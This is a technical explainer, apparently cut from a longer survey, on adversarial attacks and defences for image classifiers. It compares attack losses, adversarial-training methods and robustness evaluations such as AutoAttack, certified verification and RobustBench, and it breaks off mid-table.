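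One step can matter this much because APGD's first step has size 2ε, which under an l-infinity limit can move every pixel to the edge of the feasible set. The two losses also give that step different directions. For the logits (2, 1, 0.9), with the first class correct, cross-entropy raises both wrong logits, with 52% of the upward push on the second and 48% on the third. DLR raises the second logit and pushes the third down ten times as hard as the correct one. If the third class is the only one the attack can reach, DLR starts by moving away from it. Cross-entropy raises both wrong logits until one pulls ahead, and DLR can then concentrate on that class.

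Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that starting with cross-entropy helped when DLR was the main loss. Starting with DLR also helped when cross-entropy was the main loss, on all eight networks where they tried it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using two different losses, whichever comes first, so the results don't fully support their conclusion that cross-entropy is the better loss to start with.

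The extra steps in the best hybrid look odd at first. For each image, the attack picks the tenth-ranked class and maximises minus its targeted DLR, which is

(z_y − z_t) / (r_1 − (r_3 + r_4)/2)

Maximising this ratio lowers the correct class's logit, z_y, even though the ratio seems to reward a larger lead for that class. The tenth-ranked logit, z_t, is so low that the numerator is larger than the denominator, so lowering z_y shrinks the denominator by a greater proportion and the ratio rises. With z_y = 2, z_t = −5, r_3 = 0 and r_4 = −1, the ratio is 7/2.5 = 2.8. If z_y falls to 1.9, the ratio rises to 6.9/2.4 = 2.88. The steps also raise the third and fourth logits, which keeps several wrong classes as possible predictions.

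An attack that switches losses should recompute its best loss so far using the new loss. Cross-entropy is never negative, and DLR is never positive on a correct prediction, so every DLR value would look worse than an old cross-entropy value until the attack succeeds.

### A margin between probabilities

The probability margin attack (PMA) makes a similar shift gradually, within one formula. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, replaced the logits in the margin loss with probabilities:

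PM = p_max − p_y

where p_max is the highest wrong-class probability. The loss lies between −1 and 1 and is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Its gradient combines two cross-entropy gradients:

∇PM = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first term lowers the probability of the correct class, and the second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. With equal weights instead of p_y and p_max, the formula would give the gradient of the ordinary margin loss, because log p_max − log p_y equals the difference between the two logits.

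The table shows, for three classes, how much of each loss's upward push on the two wrong classes goes to the weaker one. The effect is easiest to see in this split.

| Probabilities (correct class first) | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 40% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 40% | 2.5% | 0% |

Far from the decision boundary, maximising the probability margin pushes the input towards both wrong classes, as maximising cross-entropy does, but close to the boundary it pushes almost entirely towards the more probable of the two.

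In APGD with 100 steps, maximising the probability margin gave lower robust accuracy than maximising cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss on all 29 networks that Xie and colleagues tested. On the WideResNet-28-10, the gain over the next-best loss was small, with robust accuracy of 68.00%, compared with 68.17% for DLR, 68.18% for the margin loss and 70.19% for cross-entropy. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was on average 1.22 points lower with the probability margin than with the best of the other three losses.

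The ranking of the older losses also depended on the dataset. DLR beat cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks but lost to it on seven of the 11 ImageNet networks. A loss that uses only the top few logits may be less effective with 1,000 classes.

The full PMA also divides each run into stages. With one restart, it maximises −p_y for the first quarter of its steps, then switches to the probability margin. The gradient of −p_y points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy. In each stage, the step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero. This attack left the WideResNet-28-10 with 67.33% accuracy, almost the same as AutoAttack's 67.31%, in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time.

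Most of that gain came from the stages and step sizes. An older attack with the same procedure but ordinary logit margins left 67.42%, so in that setting the new formula contributed only 0.09 points.

The probability margin's gradient can vanish on very confident predictions, as cross-entropy's does. Xie and colleagues could not have found this weakness in their tests, because they used adversarially trained networks from the top of a leaderboard, which are unlikely to be that confident. On a network with very large logits, like Atzmon and colleagues', the attack would probably fail unless the evaluator rescaled the logits first.

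### SDM's staged losses

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), the attack that Liu and colleagues designed to avoid high-loss non-adversarial examples, also begins by maximising −p_y. It then moves through several further stages, each starting where the last one ended. While the prediction is correct, the loss in stage n is essentially

(p_max − p_y) / (p_max − q_n)

where q_n is the n-th highest probability. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In stage 2, q_2 is p_max itself, so only the constant remains and the attack follows the direction of the probability margin. From stage 3 on, the ratio works much like DLR. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the stage 3 loss is −0.1/0.1 = −1. Moving 0.05 from the third class to the fourth raises it to −0.1/0.15 = −0.67. Each stage thus takes probability from another minor class, which leaves more for the strongest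 wrong class. A 500-step run goes through five stages of 25 steps and repeats the whole cycle four times.

At an l-infinity limit of 8/255, SDM had a higher success rate than APGD on all 24 combinations of network, dataset and defence, by 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. How much of this gain is due to SDM's new loss depends on which loss APGD used, which Liu and colleagues don't state. It was probably cross-entropy, because on a ResNet-34 trained with a defence called MART, APGD succeeded on 49.37% of images, close to the 48.47% for PGD with cross-entropy and well below the 53.70% for C&W, which uses a margin loss. The same pattern appears on most of the other defences under this limit. If APGD used cross-entropy, the comparison doesn't show that SDM is stronger than APGD with a better loss.

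AutoAttack, which includes targeted DLR, beat SDM on six of eight combinations. Its average advantage across all eight was 0.25 points, but SDM needed only 15% to 20% of AutoAttack's computation.

SDM's lead over APGD also disappeared at larger perturbation limits. The table gives success rates for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

| l-infinity limit | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.81% | 33.21% |
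| 8/255 | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| 12/255 | 79.79% | 80.16% |
| 16/255 | 92.93% | 92.63% |
| 20/255 | 98.27% | 97.92% |
| 24/255 | 99.60% | 99.46% |

APGD was stronger than SDM at limits of 16/255 and above in Liu and colleagues' figures, although they write that SDM was the strongest attack at every limit. APGD also led under l2 limits of 1.5 and above on the same dataset. The differences are small, at most 0.53 points. One possible reason is that a larger feasible set contains more adversarial examples, so the choice of loss matters less and a wide search matters more. APGD's first steps grow with the perturbation limit, while SDM's step size stays fixed throughout the run.

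## Does training on higher-loss examples make a more robust model?

Adversarial training defends a network by running an attack at every update and training the network on the resulting examples. If the attack is too weak, the network may learn to resist only that attack and have no robustness against a stronger one. Once the attack is reasonably good, raising the loss further has brought smaller gains in robustness, and doing so early in training may be harmful.

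### Why training needs the maximum

Adversarial training changes the weights θ to reduce the worst-case loss on each image:

φ(θ) = max over x′ in S of L(θ, x′, y)

It therefore needs the gradient of φ with respect to the weights. This looks difficult, because changing the weights also changes which x′ has the highest loss. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, removes the difficulty. If a single point x* maximises the loss, then

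∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x*, y)

So a training program can find x*, hold it fixed and differentiate the ordinary loss.

Suppose a model has one weight θ, and an attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximise the loss θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 0.5, the loss is highest at δ = 0.5. The worst-case loss is θ²/2, so its slope with respect to θ is 0.5. Differentiating the loss with δ held fixed gives a slope of δ, so the maximiser gives the correct slope. A search that stopped at δ = 0.2 would give 0.2 instead. A search that never left δ = 0 would give zero, and training would stop even though the worst-case loss could still fall. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of the same failure.

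The theorem requires a closed and bounded feasible set and a loss that is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously with both weights and input. Units that compute max(0, z) violate the condition on the loss at isolated points, but Mądry and colleagues expect that training will never encounter those points in practice.

A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the exact maximum over some smaller region, so the update still reduces the worst-case loss there. This doesn't guarantee a reduction over the whole feasible set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD, and relies on the fact that adversarial training works well in practice.

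### When several points share the highest loss

Mądry and colleagues also derived a corollary that, when an image has several maximisers, a step against the gradient at any one of them reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false, because the step reduces the loss at the chosen maximiser but may raise it at another.

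In a talk, co-author Volkan Cevher gives a counterexample with the loss θδ, where δ is between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Training on δ = 1 makes θ negative, and the worst-case loss, |θ|, goes up. But θ = 0 was already the best possible weight, so no step could have helped.

The problem also arises when a better step exists. Suppose two adversarial examples for one image have equal losses, and the gradients of those losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The table shows the effect of a step of 0.1 times each direction, treating the losses as linear in the weights.

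| Step against | Change in first loss | Change in second loss | Change in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient, (1, 2) | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Second gradient, (1, −2) | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Their average, (1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A smaller step would shrink the increase but not remove it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several adversarial examples per image and looks for the best combination of their gradients.

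Exact ties may be rare on real networks. Cevher's evidence is that PGD runs from different starting points end far apart with similar, but not necessarily equal, losses. But a near tie can cause the same problem. If the first loss in the example started 0.01 higher, a step of 0.1 against its gradient would still raise the worst-case loss from 0.01 to 0.3.

On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still works better on networks with the usual max(0, z) units and batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations. They say current theory can't explain this. The objection corrects the theory but gives no practical reason to abandon PGD training on such networks.

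### What a weak inner search does

The outer minimisation reduces the attained loss, which can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding high-loss points. Training against the one-step attack FGSM can reduce the loss for the second reason.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way. The final model classified 94.22% of test images correctly under FGSM, but only 1.49% under ten-step PGD and none under APGD. It classified just 75.43% of unaltered images correctly, so FGSM failed completely as an attack and made the images easier for the model to classify.

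Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training images. This can happen suddenly. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM jumped around the 13th epoch (pass through the data) on both training and test images, while test accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

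But FGSM doesn't always fail. Wong and colleagues varied its starting point and step size, and tested the resulting CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 46.06% | 12.2 |
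| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A step of 16/255 moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed interval, wherever it started, while a step of 10/255 leaves about three values in eight short of the edge. If the loss were linear, the larger step would always reach a loss at least as high, yet training with it produced a network with no robustness. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the restricted set of changes at the edge. More varied examples may therefore matter more to one-step training than a higher predicted loss.

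### Measuring how well the inner problem is solved

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure of how close a search is to finishing, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

c(x′) = max over u in S of (u − x′) · ∇L(x′)

The value c is the largest further gain in loss predicted from the gradient at x′ anywhere in the feasible set. Suppose a two-pixel image has a limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel, a gradient of (0.4, −0.3) and a current change of (0.1, 0.02). The first pixel's change is already at its best value. The second pixel's change could move by 0.12, from 0.02 to −0.1, so c = 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036.

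An FOSC of zero means that the gradient indicates no further gain in loss, which is true at a poor local maximum as well as at the best one. It is also true wherever the gradient vanishes, so a search stalled by gradient masking would get a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD and grouped its adversarial examples by FOSC. The network had higher loss and lower accuracy on groups with lower FOSC. They then trained networks with 20-step PGD, varying the step size between networks. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks and the FOSC values closest to zero, but the distributions of attained loss were almost identical across step sizes. They concluded that FOSC predicts robustness better than the loss does. However, the losses came from different networks, so similar values don't imply that PGD was equally successful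 at maximizing each network's loss.

The timing of the strong attack also mattered, because replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs made the final network more robust. Wang and colleagues used this finding to develop dynamic training, which stops PGD on an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold. For CIFAR-10, the threshold fell from 0.5 to zero by epoch 100. On the eight-layer network, dynamic training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.02% to 42.40%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 66.31% to 72.17%.

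They also proved a convergence result in which an error of δ in the inner search adds a term proportional to δ to the bound on the training error. This favours accurate inner searches, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single peak in each feasible set, and Mądry and colleagues found many peaks.

### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, deliberately trained on lower-loss examples. If the feasible set contains confidently misclassified points, their method aims for the one with the lowest loss; otherwise it still maximises the loss. In practice, PGD stops τ steps after it first fools the network. When τ equals the full number of steps, this is ordinary PGD training.

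They argue that examples far past the decision boundary are too hard to learn from. In a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, full 20-step PGD made the classes overlap heavily in a late layer's outputs. Stopping at the first error largely avoided this. Increasing τ kept lowering accuracy on unaltered images, but robust accuracy levelled off at a τ of about 2.

The table compares friendly and dynamic training with ordinary PGD training on wide CIFAR-10 networks, all tested at 8/255.

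| Training method | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the same training limit, friendly training gained two points on unaltered images and almost nothing in robustness. Its larger robustness gain came with a doubled training limit, so the lower-loss examples can't explain all of it. They may still have made the larger limit usable. On a ResNet-18, ordinary PGD training failed above about 15/255, while friendly training with a small τ still worked.

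Dynamic training gained 2.9 points under PGD but only half a point under C&W, so part of its advantage may be specific to the attack used in training. Some of the gains could also come from differences in the training set-up, because the figures for ordinary training are from Mądry and colleagues' original paper.

### Robust overfitting

The length of training can matter more than any of these changes. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarial training past a certain point keeps reducing the loss on attacked training images but increases it on attacked test images. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

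A better inner search can prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a model resists weak attacks but not strong ones. Robust overfitting, in which the model is more robust on training images than on test images, may still occur.

Rice and colleagues showed that ordinary PGD training matched TRADES, which had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, when they kept the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). They chose that checkpoint on the test set, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. Still, training too long lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, about twice the largest gain from dynamic or friendly training in the table above, so comparisons of inner attacks need to use the same stopping rule for every network.

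### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attacker's use of cross-entropy loss. A defender can safely minimise cross-entropy because a low enough value guarantees few errors, but an attacker may maximise it without causing any errors. In BETA adversarial training, the attacker therefore maximises the margin for each wrong class, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on the resulting example.

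The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, at the checkpoint that did best on held-out validation images and at the last checkpoint.

| Training method | Ten-step PGD, best | Ten-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 44.02% | 43.22% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
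| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

Between the two checkpoints, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 6.84 points, while that of the network trained with ten-step BETA fell by 0.28. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by only 1.74 points, but APGD was the weaker attack on that network's last checkpoint, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the overfitting was mild.

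BETA training largely avoided robust overfitting in this set-up, but this doesn't show that cross-entropy causes the overfitting. BETA also runs nine searches per image instead of one, which changes the variety of the training examples and the amount of computation. Training with nine targeted cross-entropy searches would help to separate these effects. A mismatch between loss and error also doesn't explain by itself why the network gets better on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images.

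With early stopping, the advantage almost disappears. At their best checkpoints, models trained with ten-step BETA and PGD differ by 0.04 points under APGD, although BETA computes about nine times as many attack gradients.

### How much does a better search help?

In BETA training, going from 5 to 10 steps raised final robust accuracy under APGD by 3.1 points, but going from 10 to 20 raised it by only another 1.1. Wang and colleagues found little difference between PGD training with 10 steps and with 40, using a step size of ε/6.

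Training with more steps takes more compute. *SORA* (2026) counts 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch for ten-step PGD training, and three of each for two-step training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compared a three-step network and a 40-step network with one trained without input gradients. As the l2 limit grew, the 40-step network became more robust than the one trained without input gradients at a relative limit of 0.012 to 0.014, and the three-step network did so only at 0.020 to 0.025. Between those limits, the 40-step network was therefore more robust than the three-step one, but its training needed about ten times as many passes.

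*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses APGD as the inner attack during training, but it studies Muon, an optimiser for the weights. Its design can't show whether APGD's examples train a more robust network than PGD's. A direct test would train the same network with each attack, give both attacks the same number of gradient computations, and choose checkpoints using the same validation images.

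## How can one check that no stronger attack was missed?

Robust accuracy under one attack doesn't show whether a stronger attack would have lowered it further. Evaluators can test whether the search could have raised the loss further, or look for adversarial examples that it missed, but only a proof can show that none remain.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the loss during the run | The loss was still rising when the attack stopped | Whether there is a higher peak elsewhere |
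| Add iterations or restarts | The search was too short or depended on its starting point | Whether the loss leads the search away from errors |
| Change the loss, or attack without gradients | The network misclassifies images that had survived | Whether an untried attack would find more |
| Verify the network | An adversarial example, or a proof that none exists | Images for which the verifier finds neither |

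### Loss curves, iterations and restarts

If the best loss found so far is still rising at the end of a run, the attack needed more iterations. A flat curve doesn't prove that the attack found the highest loss, because a run can also level off on a lower peak or when its steps are too large. It doesn't prove that the image is robust either, because even the global maximum of cross-entropy can lie at a correctly classified point, as it did for the linear classifier with three classes.

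Averaging the loss over all images can also hide an attack's progress. Suppose the loss has levelled off on 990 of 1,000 images but rises by another 0.5 on the other ten. The average rises by only 0.005, which is hard to see on a plot, yet robust accuracy could fall by one percentage point if those ten images become misclassified. It helps to plot the loss only for images that are still classified correctly, and to count new errors as the iterations increase.

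If none of r independent restarts succeeds, the share of starting points that lead to an adversarial example is probably below about 3/r. After 100 failures, for example, that share is probably below 3%, because a share of 3% or more would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The limit never reaches zero, so failed restarts can't rule out an adversarial example, and one is enough to make an image non-robust.

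Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, ran three common checks on a defence that rescales a network's internal activations. They increased PGD from 1 to 200 iterations and raised the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 64/255, and both changes lowered robust accuracy. They also compared attacks that use gradients with one that doesn't, and the one without gradients was the weakest. All three results are what one would expect without gradient masking. The table shows robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without the defence.

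| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.54 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 |
| C&W, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 |

On the defended network, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by almost ten points more than 100-step PGD did, even though going from 20 to 100 PGD steps had lowered it by only 1.65 points. The loss is a likely reason, since 30 steps of C&W made a stronger attack than 100 steps of PGD on this network but a slightly weaker one on the undefended network. Adding steps with the same loss couldn't have revealed a problem with the loss. The defence still helps under AutoAttack, but by 3 points instead of 9.5.

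*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a similar gap between PGD and AutoAttack for a network with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### Four attacks in one test

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not depend on one loss or one kind of search. It combines four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 iterations.
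- APGD with targeted DLR, in one run of 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, also in nine targeted runs of 100 iterations.
- Square Attack, in one run of 5,000 queries to the network.

FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. Let M = z_t − z_y be the margin of a target class t, which is negative while the correct class leads, and let g be its gradient. FAB treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the smallest l-infinity change that reaches this flat boundary has size

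|M| / (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|)

With M = −0.6 and g = (4, −2), the size is 0.6/6 = 0.1, and the change is (0.1, −0.1). The real boundary is curved, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new point, favoring points close to the original image. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. An untargeted version needs the gradients of all K logits at every step, so AutoAttack uses the targeted version.

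Square Attack needs only the network's output scores. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve its loss. Zero or misleading gradients therefore don't affect it, but it usually finds fewer adversarial examples than a gradient-based attack when the gradients are good.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. To save time, Croce and colleagues run the attacks in sequence on RobustBench, giving each one only the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

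In 2020, Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. For all but one, AutoAttack left lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Some of the papers had used only part of the test set, which might explain small differences but hardly the large ones. For the remaining model, AutoAttack left robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which took far more computation.

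None of the four attacks was reliable alone. The table shows each attack's largest shortfall against the best of the four on the same model.

| Attack | Defence | Robust accuracy under this attack | Under the best single attack | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted DLR | k-winners-take-all | 32.34% | 20.44% (Square) | 11.90 |
| FAB | k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 20.44% (Square) | 58.84 |
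| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues | 71.43% | 0.53% (targeted DLR) | 70.90 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% (targeted DLR and FAB) | 89.48 |

Targeted DLR was the safest single attack, beating the published evaluation on 45 of the 49 models. FAB beat it on 39, APGD with cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17. But Square Attack beat the published evaluation on all nine MNIST models, where it was usually the strongest of the four attacks.

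On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the other three attacks add little to the targeted DLR attack. On Mądry and colleagues' network, adding them lowers robust accuracy from 44.28% to 44.04%. They matter more when different attacks succeed on different images. On a network trained with bilateral adversarial training, robust accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four together.

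Running only one attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested a face classifier with a privacy defence on 1,024 images at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Robust accuracy was 0.9% under each version of APGD, 16.9% under FAB and 88.8% under Square Attack. Together the attacks broke every image, so the network's true robust accuracy on those images was zero.

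### Proofs that no adversarial example exists

AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples, and comparing it with other attacks can't show how many. A verifier can help by trying to prove that the network correctly classifies every point in an image's feasible set. True robust accuracy is at least the share of images with such a proof and at most the accuracy measured under attack.

One of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein evaluated came with such a proof. Its developers had trained it to be provably robust at ε = 0.3.

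| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model's developers | 96.38% |
| FAB | 96.84% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% |
| Square Attack | 93.97% |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% |
| Proven lower bound | 93.32% |

The true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. APGD with cross-entropy overestimated it by at least 1.36 points. This is strong evidence that AutoAttack works well on this model, but bounds this tight are unusual. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained to be certifiable.

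A small example shows why a verifier can fail on a robust image. Let the input change x range from −1 to 1, and let the margin loss be

max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1.5

A fast verifier might compute the range of each unit separately. Both units range from 0 to 1, so this gives an upper bound of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 on the margin. Because the bound is positive, the verifier can't rule out an error. But the two units are never positive together, so their sum is at most 1. The true maximum margin is therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and no adversarial example exists.

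Tjeng and colleagues call the fast kind of verifier incomplete, because it considers outputs that the network can't actually produce. A complete verifier reasons about the exact set of possible outputs and will settle every image if it has enough time. Theirs introduces a variable a, equal to 0 or 1, for each unit y = max(0, x) whose input may have either sign. If x lies between l and u, the constraints are

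y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

With a = 0, the constraints force y to be 0 and x to be at most 0. With a = 1, they force y to equal x and x to be at least 0. Each setting of these variables leaves only linear constraints, which a solver can handle exactly. Tjeng and colleagues used this method to measure PGD's overestimates on small MNIST networks.

The difficulty is the number of settings, since fifty such units have 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. A solver can rule out many at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 units because most of them were always on or always off over the input range, and so needed no variable. On one MNIST network with ε = 0.1, this took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they computed the units' ranges without using the perturbation limit, the ranges were wider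 and the average rose to 58 seconds.

A larger perturbation limit also widens the ranges, as does each additional layer if the verifier's errors accumulate. Exact verification is therefore impractical for the large networks at the top of current leaderboards, so evaluators have to rely on attacks. AutoAttack's accuracy on one certified MNIST model is only indirect evidence of how much it misses on those networks.

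### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack uses the same four attacks on every network, whereas an evaluator designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper and code for reasons the defence might fail. They then look for a loss that is easy to maximise and a suitable method for maximising it, and revise both after each failed attempt. Almost all the thirteen defences they broke had already faced adaptive attacks in their original papers, but the developers had often reused an attack that broke an older defence without adjusting it to the new one.

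Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In 2021, Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, showed that at least part of the work can be. Their program searches over attack algorithms, settings and losses, and it can also alter the network that the attack uses to compute gradients:

1. Try removing layers, or replacing their gradients with those of a smooth approximation, and keep the change that helps APGD most.
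2. Test 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, and keep the best quarter.
3. Double the number of images and keep the best quarter again, until one attack remains.
4. Repeat the search on the images that this attack failed to break, for a sequence of three attacks.

The program ranks attacks by how many images they cause the model to misclassify. It uses cross-entropy only to break ties, so a higher loss can't compensate for fewer misclassifications.

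Yao and colleagues compared this search with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On ten of them, the search left robust accuracy between 3.0 and 50.8 points lower than AutoAttack did. On five top adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the robust accuracies under the two methods differed by at most 0.08 points. The large gains came on defences that add something unusual to the network, such as randomness or a detector that rejects suspicious images.

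| Defence | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the automated search | With a larger search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on confidence | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, ε = 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| Random image transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% | not tested |

The two largest gains needed more computation. For the detector, the search ran eight attacks in sequence instead of three. For k-winners-take-all, it allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, and the resulting attack took about 15 times as long to run as AutoAttack. With the ordinary budget, the search would have missed most of that network's weakness too.

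In one of their tests, they took a generative classifier with 5.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and added a defence made of image compression and an output layer that hides useful gradients. Robust accuracy then rose to 15.27% under AutoAttack but was only 5.24% under the automated search. The ten-point improvement appeared because AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that the search found.

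On another detector, the strongest attack the search found was PGD with a fairly weak loss, because it produced less confident errors that the detector didn't reject. It left 3.07% robust accuracy, compared with 6.25% under AutoAttack and 0% under an attack that Tramèr and colleagues had designed by hand. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their search can only combine techniques that people have supplied.

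Developers of new defences sometimes anticipate this problem. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that compares each image's features with class averages, which depend partly on the network's own predictions for the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can flip a prediction and make those averages change abruptly. Wang warns that ordinary gradient attacks would therefore overstate the defence's robustness. An early version had looked robust only because its gradients misled the attack. Wang instead creates adversarial images on two smoother substitutes, one of which is the original classifier without the defence.

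The final version improved robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points on four CIFAR-10 networks under Wang's attacks. This evidence is limited because the tests used a quarter of the test images and 40 steps instead of AutoAttack's usual 100. Wang also gives no result for standard AutoAttack alone, so how much it would have overestimated robustness is unknown.

### RobustBench's rules and its "best known" column

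Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench for models on which a standard test is likely to work. Adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and differ from one defence to the next, so the leaderboard accepts only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. This excludes networks that first round the input to a few values, for example.
- The same input always gives the same output, with no randomness.
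- The network doesn't run an optimisation procedure to classify each image, since computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or expensive.

Developers must also describe the model in a public paper and share its weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves.

These rules don't guarantee a reliable result. The k-winners-take-all network meets all three, but 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced its robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues responded by adding a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. An attack that doesn't use gradients should rarely find much that those attacks missed. The warning can't detect a weakness that all four attacks miss.

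RobustBench now describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved next to AutoAttack's result. These two accuracies can differ enough to change the order of the leading models. MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It can block gradients, so evaluators attacked networks that use it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA leaves the network's predictions unchanged but replaces the operation with a smooth one when computing gradients. The table shows RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both at 8/255.

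| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 73.71% | 73.71% |
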